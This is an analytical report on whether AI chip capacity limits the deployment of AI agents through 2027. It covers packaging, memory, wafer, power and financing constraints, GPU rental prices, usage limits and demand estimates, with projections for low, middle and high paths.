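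Because the designers already had a high share of CoWoS capacity, they could gain little by outbidding other industries, and more packaging had to come from new capacity. The high share alone does not prove a shortage, since CoWoS exists largely to serve AI chips. The designers had more to gain by outbidding other industries for wafers, since 88% of the supply went to phones, computers and other products.

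TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but analysts' estimates put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. By these estimates, average capacity about doubled between 2024 and 2025. Sales of computing power grew 2.7 times, so each packaged wafer carried about 1.3 times as much computing power. If computing power per wafer rose by the same factor in 2026, sales growth of 2.5 times would need 1.9 times as much packaging, an average of about 100,000 wafers a month. If TSMC had stopped expanding at the end of 2025, sales could have grown only about 1.7 times in 2026.

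### Memory

The evidence of a continuing shortage is strongest for memory. CSIS reports that SK Hynix, the leading producer of HBM, has sold all its output for 2026 and stopped taking new orders for its main memory products. A new memory factory costs $15 to $20 billion and usually takes several years to start production. CSIS cites industry forecasts that the shortage will last through at least 2027. Patel also expects a severe shortage of memory.

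Another sign is HBM's share of the cost of AI chip components, which rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that share, a 20% rise in the price of HBM would add about 13% to the cost of a chip's components. Chip designers would have to accept lower margins or raise their prices, and higher prices would slow the improvement in performance per dollar.

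The shortage extends to ordinary memory (DRAM), which agents use to store KV caches and run tools. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, have moved production towards HBM. CSIS expects data centres to take about 70% of all memory output in 2026. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly secured agreements for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output, but it may buy less.

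Nvidia has already changed a product because of the shortage. Its Vera CPU, which accompanies the Rubin chip, originally supported up to 1.5 terabytes of memory. TrendForce's *Why AI Inference Is Quietly Rewriting the Memory Market?* (2026) reports that Nvidia has halved the capacity of the memory modules because its suppliers' preliminary plans for 2027 did not allocate it enough memory. A server with half the memory can keep the caches of fewer waiting agents ready for use.

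Operators can partly avoid this limit by moving caches to flash storage, which is slower but cheaper. Nvidia sells a storage rack for this purpose that holds about 9,600 terabytes. The cache for a 128,000-token session of Kimi K2.6 takes 4.5 gigabytes, so one rack could store about 2 million such caches. This helps when agents wait a long time for a test or a person, but a chip must still have an agent's cache in HBM while it generates text.

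### Wafers and the machines that make them

Processor wafers did not limit production in 2025, when the four designers used about 12% of the supply, but they could within a few years. If AI chips' use of wafers grows by a factor of 1.9 each year, the rate at which packaging would need to grow, their share of the 2025 supply would be 23% in 2026, 44% in 2027 and 84% in 2028. New factories would lower these shares. But the supply figure combines several generations of manufacturing, and the newest could run short sooner.

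Patel names ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines for the finest circuits, as the main constraint on AI computing by 2030, which fits the calculation. For now, chip designers can outbid phone and computer makers for wafers, but once AI uses most of the supply, they will need new factories, which will need ASML's machines.

### Electricity and buildings

Opinions differ most on electricity. Artificial Analysis says available power and the cost of energy increasingly limit AI capacity, and it made agents per megawatt the main result of its benchmark. Patel thinks the United States will supply the power without great difficulty. He estimated that the country would add roughly 20 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026.

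A comparison with chip sales gives this estimate some support:

1. If installation takes one quarter, the chips that start work in 2026 are those sold from October 2025 to September 2026, or about 26 million H100e by extrapolation.
2. The chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 need about 1,080 watts per H100e, including the rest of the data centre. At that rate, 26 million H100e need 28 gigawatts.
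3. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing power. If it also received 72% of the new capacity, its 20 gigawatts would correspond to 28 gigawatts worldwide.

The exact match is a coincidence, since none of the inputs is that accurate, and Patel may have meant only the power of the computing equipment. But the result doesn't suggest that a large share of the chips sold lacked electricity. Supplying enough power would be harder in 2027. If sales again grew 2.5 times and chips did 30% more computing per watt, the chips put into use that year would need about 55 gigawatts, twice as much as in 2026.

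Companies can do little now to raise that figure by starting new sites. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so one opening at the end of 2027 had to be started around the end of 2025. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million H100e. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028, more than twice OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. A delay of a few months at a site of that size would noticeably reduce the number of chips running at the end of 2027.

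Using several smaller sites reduces this risk. Anthropic, for example, is getting 1.43 gigawatts from five projects run by different developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that each developer already controlled scarce inputs such as a large power connection and permits, so the five could build at the same time.

### Finance

The same article argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers. It identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Google TPU systems of more than 1 gigawatt, and lent another $15.2 billion for the five data centres.

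For the TPUs, a separate company borrows the money, buys the hardware and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt. If it stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the hardware, and Broadcom covers part of any remaining loss. The terms show how lenders see the risk:

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
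| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Investors in B accepted the risk of an Anthropic default, which supports Epoch AI's conclusion. But they supplied only 9% of the nearly $50 billion. Broadcom or Google conditionally backs the rest, so the deal is better evidence of investors' trust in those two companies than in Anthropic.

Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in this way through 2028. At $30 billion of supported debt per gigawatt, that would be more than $600 billion. The first deal caps Broadcom's exposure at $29 billion, and its exposure to each deal falls as the developer makes its payments. Even so, suppliers may reach the limit of what they can guarantee before investors run out of money to lend.

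The Information has already described capital, rather than computing, as the primary bottleneck, in its introduction to a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Both views could be right, because a smaller cloud company without a large supplier's backing may find borrowing much harder than Anthropic did.

The hyperscalers have instead used cash from their existing businesses. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to fund further growth by borrowing, selling shares or spending savings. Capex could still grow in 2027, but its growth would depend more on lenders' confidence that AI revenue will keep rising.

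### What happens when the leading developers' share rises

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI illustrates the limit of this with a simple case. Suppose the two have 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their capacity each year while the total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year:

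- after 2.5 years, 20% × (4/3)^2.5 = 41%
- after five years, 20% × (4/3)^5 = 84%

The result is sensitive to how fast the total grows. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the two would have 59% of it after 2.5 years and would need all of it in less than four years.

OpenAI's plans fit the slower version. Epoch AI reports that the company expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, and its chips' computing power per watt keeps improving at the 2023 to 2025 rate, OpenAI would have about 20 million H100e. The world would have about 108 million in operation at the end of 2027 if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year and installation took three months. OpenAI's share would be 18%, up from 11% at the end of 2025.

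Spending follows a similar pattern, with Anthropic catching up. Epoch AI's financial data shows OpenAI's compute spending growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Epoch AI also says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

To increase their share, the two companies have to rent chips that others would otherwise use. Patel says this happens when short contracts expire and the capacity goes to the highest bidder. Smaller AI companies and other cloud customers would probably lose capacity first, because Google and Meta need many of their own chips for search and advertising.

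Once the leading developers have little capacity left to take from others, their capacity can grow only as fast as the industry's total. For it to keep quadrupling each year, the whole industry's output would have to quadruple too. With chip performance per dollar improving by 30 to 49% a year, capital spending would have to multiply by 2.7 to 3.1 each year. If it were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach at least $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI says $1 trillion is almost 1% of gross world product, and argues that spending could grow this fast only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

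Growth could slow instead and still be substantial. Suppose cumulative sales follow the current trend to about 136 million H100e by the end of 2027, and spending then stays flat. If chips kept improving by 49% a year, cumulative sales would still almost double in 2028.

### The falling cost of a given performance

Adding chips is one way to run more agents, and lowering the cost of a given level of AI performance is another. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI found in a September 2026 study that this cost falls 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter.

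Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report, describes their method. They used five tests: two of mathematics, one of science, and two of game puzzles. For each score and date, they found the cheapest model that could reach that score and calculated what it cost to run. The cost accounts for the number of tokens used, so a model with cheap tokens has no cost advantage if it needs many more of them.

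For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, for $0.30 a question in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. This price drop was much faster than average because costs fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score. At that point they fall by an average of 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year. Two years later they fall by 32% a quarter, or less than fivefold a year.

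Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge more until competitors catch up, though they did not test this. If they are right, part of the early fall in price comes from lower profits rather than from using less computing. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* repeats their warning that developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, in which case costs for other work would fall more slowly. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), found that prices fell by a factor of five to ten each year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

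Existing chips don't benefit from newer hardware, so their gain excludes the 1.49-fold annual improvement in chips. Dividing by 1.49 reduces the factor of 13 to about nine, and the range of five to ten to three to seven. The actual gain is smaller still if profit margins have fallen. The gain comes from smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, storing weights in fewer bits, and better serving software. Even a threefold gain would let the same chips do three times as much of last year's work.

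Demand for chips can still rise because cheaper answers make new uses worthwhile and models do more work on each request. According to Nvidia data cited by TrendForce, the average output per question has grown more than fivefold a year since late 2024, to between 30,000 and 40,000 tokens. Clubic reports that the research firm Gartner forecasts the inference cost of a process run by agents will rise more than fivefold by 2028, despite more efficient models.

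Customers also move to better models instead of buying last year's performance for less. Fortune (2026), using data from the corporate payments company Ramp, reports that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. That is a drop of 41% in six months, or about 23% a quarter, half the rate in Epoch AI's study. The two measure different things, since Ramp's average changes with the models customers choose. Frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September, so some customers were choosing cheaper models.

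A developer needs more chips when the amount of work grows faster than the efficiency of each chip. If the same chips can do three times as much work after a year but customers want five times as much, the developer needs 5 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 times as many chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the more customers the leading developers win, the more they spend on computing to serve them.

### Three paths to the end of 2027

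The number of agents the world's chips can serve has grown faster than their H100e, by 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. A projection can therefore use growth in agent capacity per dollar in place of growth in arithmetic per dollar. It first needs a starting number, which the following steps give in sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 20 tokens a second:

1. Companies had bought about 32 million H100e by mid-2026, and half of that was Blackwell chips. At 2.53 H100e each, there were 6.3 million of them.
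2. About 1.9 million were GB200s sold by the end of 2025. If the rest were GB300s, the Blackwells could serve 1.9 million × 28.75 + 4.4 million × 57.5 = 308 million sessions.
3. Blackwells provided 73% of all agent capacity, so the total was about 420 million sessions.
4. If installation takes one quarter, all these chips were running by the end of September 2026.

The growth projection starts from the second quarter of 2026, when 3.3 times as much agent capacity was added as a year earlier. If additions grew smoothly during the year, that quarter provided 29% of the total.

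| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in spending on chips | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Annual growth in agent capacity per dollar | 30% | 50% | 94% |
| Annual growth in agent capacity sold per quarter | 1.7 times | 2.25 times | 3.3 times |
| Delay between sale and operation at the end of 2027 | Two quarters | One quarter | One quarter |
| Growth in operating capacity, September 2026 to December 2027 | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 4.9 times |
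| DeepSeek V4 Pro sessions on all chips | 1.1 billion | 1.6 billion | 2.0 billion |
| Frontier-model sessions on all chips | 19–100 million | 28–140 million | 36–180 million |
| Frontier-model sessions on a fifth of the chips | 4–20 million | 6–28 million | 7–36 million |

The high path assumes that the past year's growth continues. Spending grows 70%, and the 94% improvement in agent capacity per dollar is the 3.3-fold growth in additions divided by the 1.7-fold growth in spending. The middle path assumes that tight cash flow slows spending. It also assumes that agent capacity per dollar improves only about as fast as arithmetic per dollar has, because operators have already made much of the one-time gain from replacing Hoppers. In the low path, memory prices limit the improvement per dollar, and late data centres add a quarter to the installation delay.

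All three paths assume that no chips retire, that sessions keep the same length, and that models and serving software stay as they were in mid-2026. The frontier rows are the DeepSeek sessions divided by 11 to 58, as Li's results imply. Nobody has published the share of chips that run agents, so the last row uses a fifth, the share Li and Bye assumed for paying customers.

Li estimates that HBM shipments through 2027 could support 1.9 billion DeepSeek sessions, which caps the projections. On the middle path, all the chips sold by the end of 2027, including those awaiting installation, could serve 2.0 billion sessions, which would require about as much memory as Li expects to ship. On the high path they could serve 2.8 billion, which would require almost 50% more memory than Li expects. Memory supply therefore rules out the high path unless newer chips get more performance from the same amount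 of memory. Rubin may make the path possible, because it has as much memory as a GB300 but scores 2.2 times as high on the Inference Performance Index.

The low path already looks somewhat pessimistic for 2026. In that path, the whole industry's additions grow by 14% a quarter, but the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters. A shortage of electricity or a loss of confidence among lenders could still bring the industry down to the low path during 2027.

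Better software could matter more than the choice of path. If efficiency triples each year from mid-2026 to the end of 2027, the number of sessions in every row would increase about fivefold for work at a fixed level of difficulty. But longer tasks and larger models could use up the whole gain.

### Published figures for 2030

The consulting firm McKinsey projects that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, according to The Information, which puts the necessary investment at close to $7 trillion. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, while Epoch AI gives $38 billion per gigawatt for a typical site. At those prices, building all 156 gigawatts from scratch would cost $5.9 to $7.8 trillion.

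McKinsey's figure of 156 gigawatts is modest compared with recent growth. AI data centres had 16 million H100e at the end of 2025 and needed about 21 gigawatts. The chips coming into use in 2026 would bring that to nearly 50. Reaching 156 gigawatts four years later would mean adding about 27 gigawatts a year, no more than in 2026. If the 156 gigawatts include data centres for other purposes, AI data centres would have to add even less.

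Epoch AI expects the recent trends in training compute, costs and data-centre size to continue through 2030, which would require far more than 27 gigawatts a year. It also warns that the leading developers cannot keep growing as fast once they use most of the world's chips, unless the economy changes greatly.

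## Judging whether capacity limits deployment

Capacity limits the deployment of agents if more chips at current prices would lead to more agents in use. Suppose a cloud company offered OpenAI another 100,000 H100e at the price it already pays. If OpenAI used them to run agents that its customers had been unable to run, capacity was limiting deployment. If it used them for research, capacity was limiting research, and customers would have no more agents than before. If it turned the offer down because customers would not pay enough for extra agents to cover the cost of the chips, demand was limiting deployment.

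The test has to hold the cost of chips fixed, because nearly every company would accept free ones. It must also assume that the chips come with electricity, memory and CPUs, because a company that has racks stored in a warehouse until it gets a grid connection would gain nothing from more racks.

### Signs of a shortage

Nobody can run this experiment on the whole industry, so analysts look for indirect signs. Each of them can have another cause.

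| Sign | What a shortage would look like | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Rental price per GPU-hour | Prices rise, even for old chips | Dearer memory, or an index that covers few deals |
| Usage limits and price rises | Smaller allowances, dearer plans | Fraud control, billing faults, a wish for higher profits |
| Waiting times and outages | Slow answers at busy hours | Software faults, or an operator that puts more users on each chip to save money |
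| Delayed or reduced products | Developers cut products that need many chips | Safety concerns, poor sales |
| Utilisation | Chips are busy nearly all the time | Chips that look busy but are waiting for data |
| Unfilled orders | The backlog grows | One very large contract, or orders for years ahead |

Products were delayed in 2026 for reasons of both computing capacity and safety. OpenAI scaled back Sora, its video generator, to free capacity for its main services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026). OpenAI also paused training twice later in the year, and those pauses were connected with safety.

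Microsoft's backlog of signed contracts is hard to interpret because it can stop growing either when customers want less or when Microsoft delivers faster. Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026) reports that the backlog stood at $677 billion at the end of September 2026, almost the same as in June, and that new bookings were 12% lower than a year earlier. Although this looks like weakening demand, Martin's *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (2026) reports that revenue growth at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose from 43% to 48% in the same quarter, and that the company expected 49 to 50% in the next. The backlog had also risen sharply a year earlier because of a single commitment by OpenAI.

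Azure's quarter comes close to the test, because Microsoft added 24 data centres and sales grew faster. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room* quotes the analyst Dan Ives: "The capacity landed and demand filled it." The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026) reports that revenue at Google's cloud division doubled to $30.7 billion in the same period. These results are good evidence that customers wanted more cloud computing, but weaker evidence about agents, because cloud revenue also includes ordinary business software and chips that developers rent for training.

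### Rental prices in 2026

According to Epoch AI, GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. Most indices show larger rises since. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases between January and late October of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, using Andreessen Horowitz figures based on data from a firm called Ornn. Even the A100, released in 2020, cost more to rent than in January. Buyers would have little reason to pay more for a six-year-old chip if they could easily get newer ones.

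The indices show different price movements over the period, though. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news report on the same Ornn data, says that H100 and B200 prices fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter and began to recover only in April and May. In April, Broadband Breakfast reported a rise of about 48% "in recent months". An analyst in March could have concluded that chips were scarce or plentiful, depending on the index.

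The Russian report also gives different increases for the year, including 143% for the H200 and 9% for the A100. Andreessen Horowitz gave the same range, but for how far prices exceeded what they would be if a chip lost its value evenly over six years.

Price levels are just as hard to compare:

| Date in 2026 | Chip | Price per hour | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | H100 | Just under $2 | Silicon Data's rental rates |
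| August | H100 | Close to $3 | Silicon Data's rental rates |
| Mid-October | H100 | $2.74 | Transactions at specialised clouds |
| Mid-October | H100 | $3.53 | Median of 36 advertised prices |
| January | B200 | Just under $5 | Silicon Data's rental rates |
| August | B200 | $5.50–5.80 | Silicon Data's rental rates |
| 28 November | B200 | $9.52 | An "implied" price |
| 28 November | B300 | $10.85 | An "implied" price |

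The Silicon Data figures come from *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), the October figures from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the November figures from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). In October the advertised price of an H100 was 29% above the price in actual transactions, so an analyst who switched from transaction prices to advertised prices would record a 29% rise even if neither had changed. The November prices may not be what customers paid, and the B200 price rose that week while the B300 price fell.

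Most capacity is on long contracts, which these prices don't cover. At $9.52 an hour, a B200 costs about $3.76 per H100e-hour, more than twice the $1.30 to $1.60 that buyers on long contracts were paying in August 2025. A gap of that size suggests that chips available immediately are scarce, but it doesn't show that agents are the reason. The Russian report on the Ornn data notes that the published statistics cannot separate agents from other corporate uses, or rising demand from shortages of hardware and electricity.

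### Usage limits and what developers say about them

Anthropic's limits are the best documented. In late March 2026 the company tightened them on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time, according to *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (LongYield, 2026). *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (The Letter Two, 2026) explains that customers used up their allowance faster during those hours, but their total allowance stayed the same. The tighter limits applied for 30 of the 168 hours in a week, which suggests that Anthropic was short of capacity at the peak and had room at other times.

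Axios reported that paying customers still ran into limits and outages in April. That month GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, paused new sign-ups for its coding assistant, Copilot. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) adds that Anthropic's attempts to free capacity accidentally made its coding agent, Claude Code, perform worse at least three times, once for over a month.

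Executives said much the same. In a memo that Kim obtained, OpenAI told investors in April that "compute is now a product constraint". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold, according to AI Productivity, a website citing CNBC. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had warned of limits on computing in November 2025.

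These speakers had reasons to emphasise a shortage. OpenAI was arguing that its larger fleet gave it an advantage, and scarce chips are a more flattering explanation for poor service than bad planning or faulty software. Anthropic's October prospectus is stronger evidence, because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in such a document. In it, Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to Tom's Hardware.

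Anthropic has loosened some limits since the summer. It raised the weekly allowance for Claude Code by 25% from 14 September and called the change permanent (Saini, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, 2026). On 30 October it began removing the cap on use within any five hours for subscribers to its $200 plan, but left the weekly limit unchanged (Infobae, *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x*, 2026). Those subscribers can now use a week's allowance in a short burst, which would be risky for Anthropic to allow if its chips were full at busy times. However, it kept the right to add other limits to manage the load (Soha, *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude*, 2026).

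Customers can also hit usage limits for reasons unrelated to chips. Exame's *Reset de uso do Claude* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic admitted that faults had made its service deduct more usage than customers had consumed, and offered them a free reset. One customer had complained of using up a weekly limit in about 30 hours, according to Kiến Thức's *Anthropic tặng lượt reset hạn mức Claude cho thuê bao trả phí*. Anthropic did not say how long the faults had lasted, so it is unclear how many of the autumn's complaints they caused.

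### Comparing token demand with supply

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand could be between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at two large companies do. Using the serving model described earlier, it estimated that Blackwell chips could supply 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second.

1. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 24 million each per day. With 25 tokens of input for each token of output, that is about 1 million output tokens.
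2. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That would buy 5 million output tokens at the price of Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million at the price of Kimi K2.6.
3. There are about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. That makes about 14 million daily users.
4. At 1 to 25 million output tokens each, they would use 14 to 350 trillion a day, or about 160 million to 4 billion a second.

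It is hard to believe that demand would reach the upper end at current prices. Apple's $300 a day is an allowance, and most engineers may not spend all of it. If 14 million people each spent $300 on 250 working days, they would pay about $1.05 trillion a year, roughly 16 times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Use at Meta's level would cost about $12 per person per working day at Kimi's prices, or $42 billion a year for all 14 million people, which is much more plausible.

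Epoch AI says it would be hard to meet all this demand with current Blackwell chips if each request had 128,000 tokens of input. But the top of the range assumes requests of 25,000 tokens, and the same money buys less output when requests are longer. At Kimi's prices, $300 would buy about 7 million output tokens a day with the longer requests, instead of 25 million. Demand would then be about 1.1 billion tokens a second, roughly twice the 500 million that the chips could supply. Caching roughly triples supply for such requests, which would be enough to meet the demand if the chips did nothing else.

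The Blackwell chips could have processed between 64 and 180 billion tokens a second on a model like Kimi K2.6, but recorded use was about 3 to 8% of that. The newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion a second, probably counting both input and output.

That doesn't mean more than 90% of the chips were idle. Developers used many of them for training and research, some were not yet installed, and leading models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. A provider also needs enough chips for its busiest hour. Demand can also be higher than recorded use, because records of tokens served leave out requests that providers refused or that customers never made because of limits.

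For OpenAI the comparison is inconclusive. Its models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in autumn 2025, or 220 million a second. By December the Blackwells it used for inference could have produced 1.1 billion a second if they had run Kimi K2.6 with short requests. GPT-5 probably needed 1.6 to 9 times as much arithmetic per token, which reduces that to between 120 and 700 million a second. So OpenAI's use could have been anywhere from a third of what these chips could serve to almost twice that, in which case its older Hoppers would have served the rest.

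Growth is the stronger part of Epoch AI's argument. Google's token count and Exponential View's world total both grew about tenfold in a year, while the capacity to serve a fixed model grew 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of use to capacity would rise 2.9-fold a year. Use would reach the limit in a little over two years if it started at a tenth of capacity, and in about one year if it started at a third. If capacity instead grew 4.6-fold a year, as Li later found for agents, use would take three years to reach the limit from a tenth.

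Epoch AI admits several weaknesses in these figures. It doesn't know whether small or large models account for the growth in tokens, or how much longer requests have become. Prices also fell. GPT-4o, for example, cost a quarter to a sixth as much as GPT-4 at launch, so demand would have grown less than tenfold at constant prices. The comparison also leaves out efficiency improvements, which can reduce demand for large models by making small ones good enough, or increase it by making new uses worthwhile.

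### What OpenRouter's data adds

Agents' token use has grown faster still. Tom's Hardware reported that in August 2026 agents were using a seven-day average of 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. Agents had first overtaken people in February, when each used about 0.5 trillion. By August, agents' use had grown 14-fold and people's 2.8-fold.

More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, so less than 1.1 trillion were new text, fewer than the total number of tokens people used. Cached tokens accounted for nearly all the relative growth, so the amount of arithmetic needed has grown much more slowly than the token count.

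The division between agents and people is an estimate. OpenRouter classifies each customer's access key as agentic, human or mixed, using a score based on seven signals, such as how often the model calls tools and the time between requests. The mixed group grew 4.7-fold, and the agents' lead depends on how much of that group's traffic comes from agents. OpenRouter also counts tokens regardless of price and covers a small part of the market. If its figures are daily amounts, agents and people together used about 100 million tokens a second, around 2% of the world total that Exponential View had estimated some months before.

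### Evidence that something else is the limit

Several writers argue that the industry wastes the chips it already has. The opinion article *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026) contrasts companies whose chips sit idle with start-ups that cannot get any. The Chinese article *都在说缺算力，90% 的AI芯片却被「浪费」了？* (虎嗅网, 2026) cites an investor's remark that utilisation at laboratories such as xAI may be under 10%.

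The Chinese article treats that 10% as a share of peak arithmetic speed, which does not support its conclusion that the other 90% of the computing power sits idle. A chip can be busy all day and still reach only a small part of its peak speed, especially in decode. The article says the best teams reach 60 to 70% in training, so the sixfold gain it promises would require nearly perfect engineering everywhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* found that the leading developers can use only 20 to 30% of the world's capacity, but the Chinese article cites its title as evidence that laboratories are hoarding chips.

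Some of the waste is real. The article says that chips used for training spend 30 to 65% of their time waiting for data from storage. In TechRadar's *Uncovering the operational blind spots driving GPU overspend*, a manager at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, describes programs that reserve several GPUs but do most of their work on a CPU, and abandoned programs that still hold chips. ZeroUno's *Data center sottoutilizzati* points out that low utilisation can mean weak demand, a deliberate reserve or a delay in some other component. Only weak demand is evidence that additional chips would go unused.

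Slow adoption by companies is better evidence of a limit on demand. In a McKinsey survey cited by Tom's Hardware, 40% of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. More chips would do little for the rest in the short run if they still have to choose tasks, connect their data and decide what an agent may do. A lower price might persuade some of them to start sooner, but the survey doesn't separate price from other obstacles.

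Human review can limit deployment even in a company that uses agents heavily. Suppose ten engineers can each spend one hour a day checking agents' work, and checking takes 12 minutes for each hour of work attempted. They can check 50 hours of work a day, about the output of six full-time people. The company would not benefit from more agents on that kind of work until it finds a faster way to check it.

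Anthropic's slowing revenue growth may also reflect slowing demand. Revenue grew by 147% between the first and second quarters of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, but by only 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products may be nearing saturation. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts more weight on competition from OpenAI and dissatisfaction with some of Anthropic's models, and expects growth to pick up again. A shortage of chips would also slow growth, so the slowdown alone can't show whether demand or capacity is the limit.

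Cheaper models complicate the test because capacity can be short for one model and plentiful for another. Li estimates that the same hardware can run 11 to 58 times as many DeepSeek V4 Pro agents as frontier agents. A customer whose task needs the best model may therefore have to wait when a customer with an easier task would not.

### Kinds of spare capacity

Chips count as spare only if they could serve more inference now without displacing more valuable work. Many of the chips that people describe as idle therefore don't qualify.

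| Kind | Example | Could it serve agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Off-peak hours | Nights and weekends at a chat or coding service | Yes, if the task can wait |
| Older chips | A100, H100 | Yes, with smaller models or slower service |
| Reserved but unused | Chips that a company has rented but hardly uses | Yes, once the holder gives them up |
| Chips without power | New racks in a warehouse | No, until the site has electricity |

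**Off-peak hours** are probably the most useful for agents. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic encouraged customers to move work out of the busiest hours, which suggests that it had spare capacity at other times. A long coding task can run overnight, but an engineer who wants to correct the agent as it works needs it to run during the day. AI developers also run research in quiet hours, so only part of the off-peak capacity is spare.

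**Older chips** seem to be mostly in use already. If many A100s and H100s were idle, their rental prices would probably be falling. *Какая амортизация GPU?* suggests that more efficient models keep old hardware in demand by getting more work out of it. Even Nvidia's V100, almost ten years old, can run some medium-sized models. But a Hopper chip serves so few agents on a large model that even many idle ones would add little capacity for such agents.

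**Reserved capacity** is hard to measure because the holder has no reason to publish it. Outsiders cannot use it without the holder's consent, and a company may keep some chips free in case others fail. The transfer of Colossus 1 to Anthropic is the clearest example of a company releasing chips it did not need. Idle chips inside an ordinary business are less likely to reach the market, because they may sit in groups too small to hold a large model and the business may not want outsiders' programs on its servers.

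**Chips without power** have attracted attention because of Amazon. Singh (2026), in *Explained*, summarises a Business Insider report that Amazon stored some GB300 racks until its sites had power. According to the report, Amazon expected about $5 billion of these racks in August 2026 and around $3 billion a month after that. At about $43,000 a chip, deliveries from August to October would total roughly 650,000 H100e. Even if Amazon had stored them all, they would equal only 2 to 2.5% of the world's operating stock. The effect would be much larger if every large cloud company stored chips on that scale, but no count of such chips exists.

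Some of the power these chips need may already be on site. In TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*, Nvidia's Rod Evans said that 60 to 70% of the electricity an AI data centre draws goes to AI work, and that engineers design the sites for peak load and outages. Operators could use part of that reserve to run more chips, and Nvidia would profit if they did, but the sites would have less protection against failures.

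### Who goes without

When capacity is short, developers ration it by price, by limits and queues, and by moving users to smaller models. Anthropic's subscriptions combine all of these. The basic paid plan costs $20 a month, the $100 plan allows five times as much weekly use, and the $200 plan allows ten times as much, so the price per unit of use is about the same on every plan. According to Infobae, the more expensive plans also give priority at busy times, and the $100 plan limits use of the costly Fable models to half the weekly allowance.

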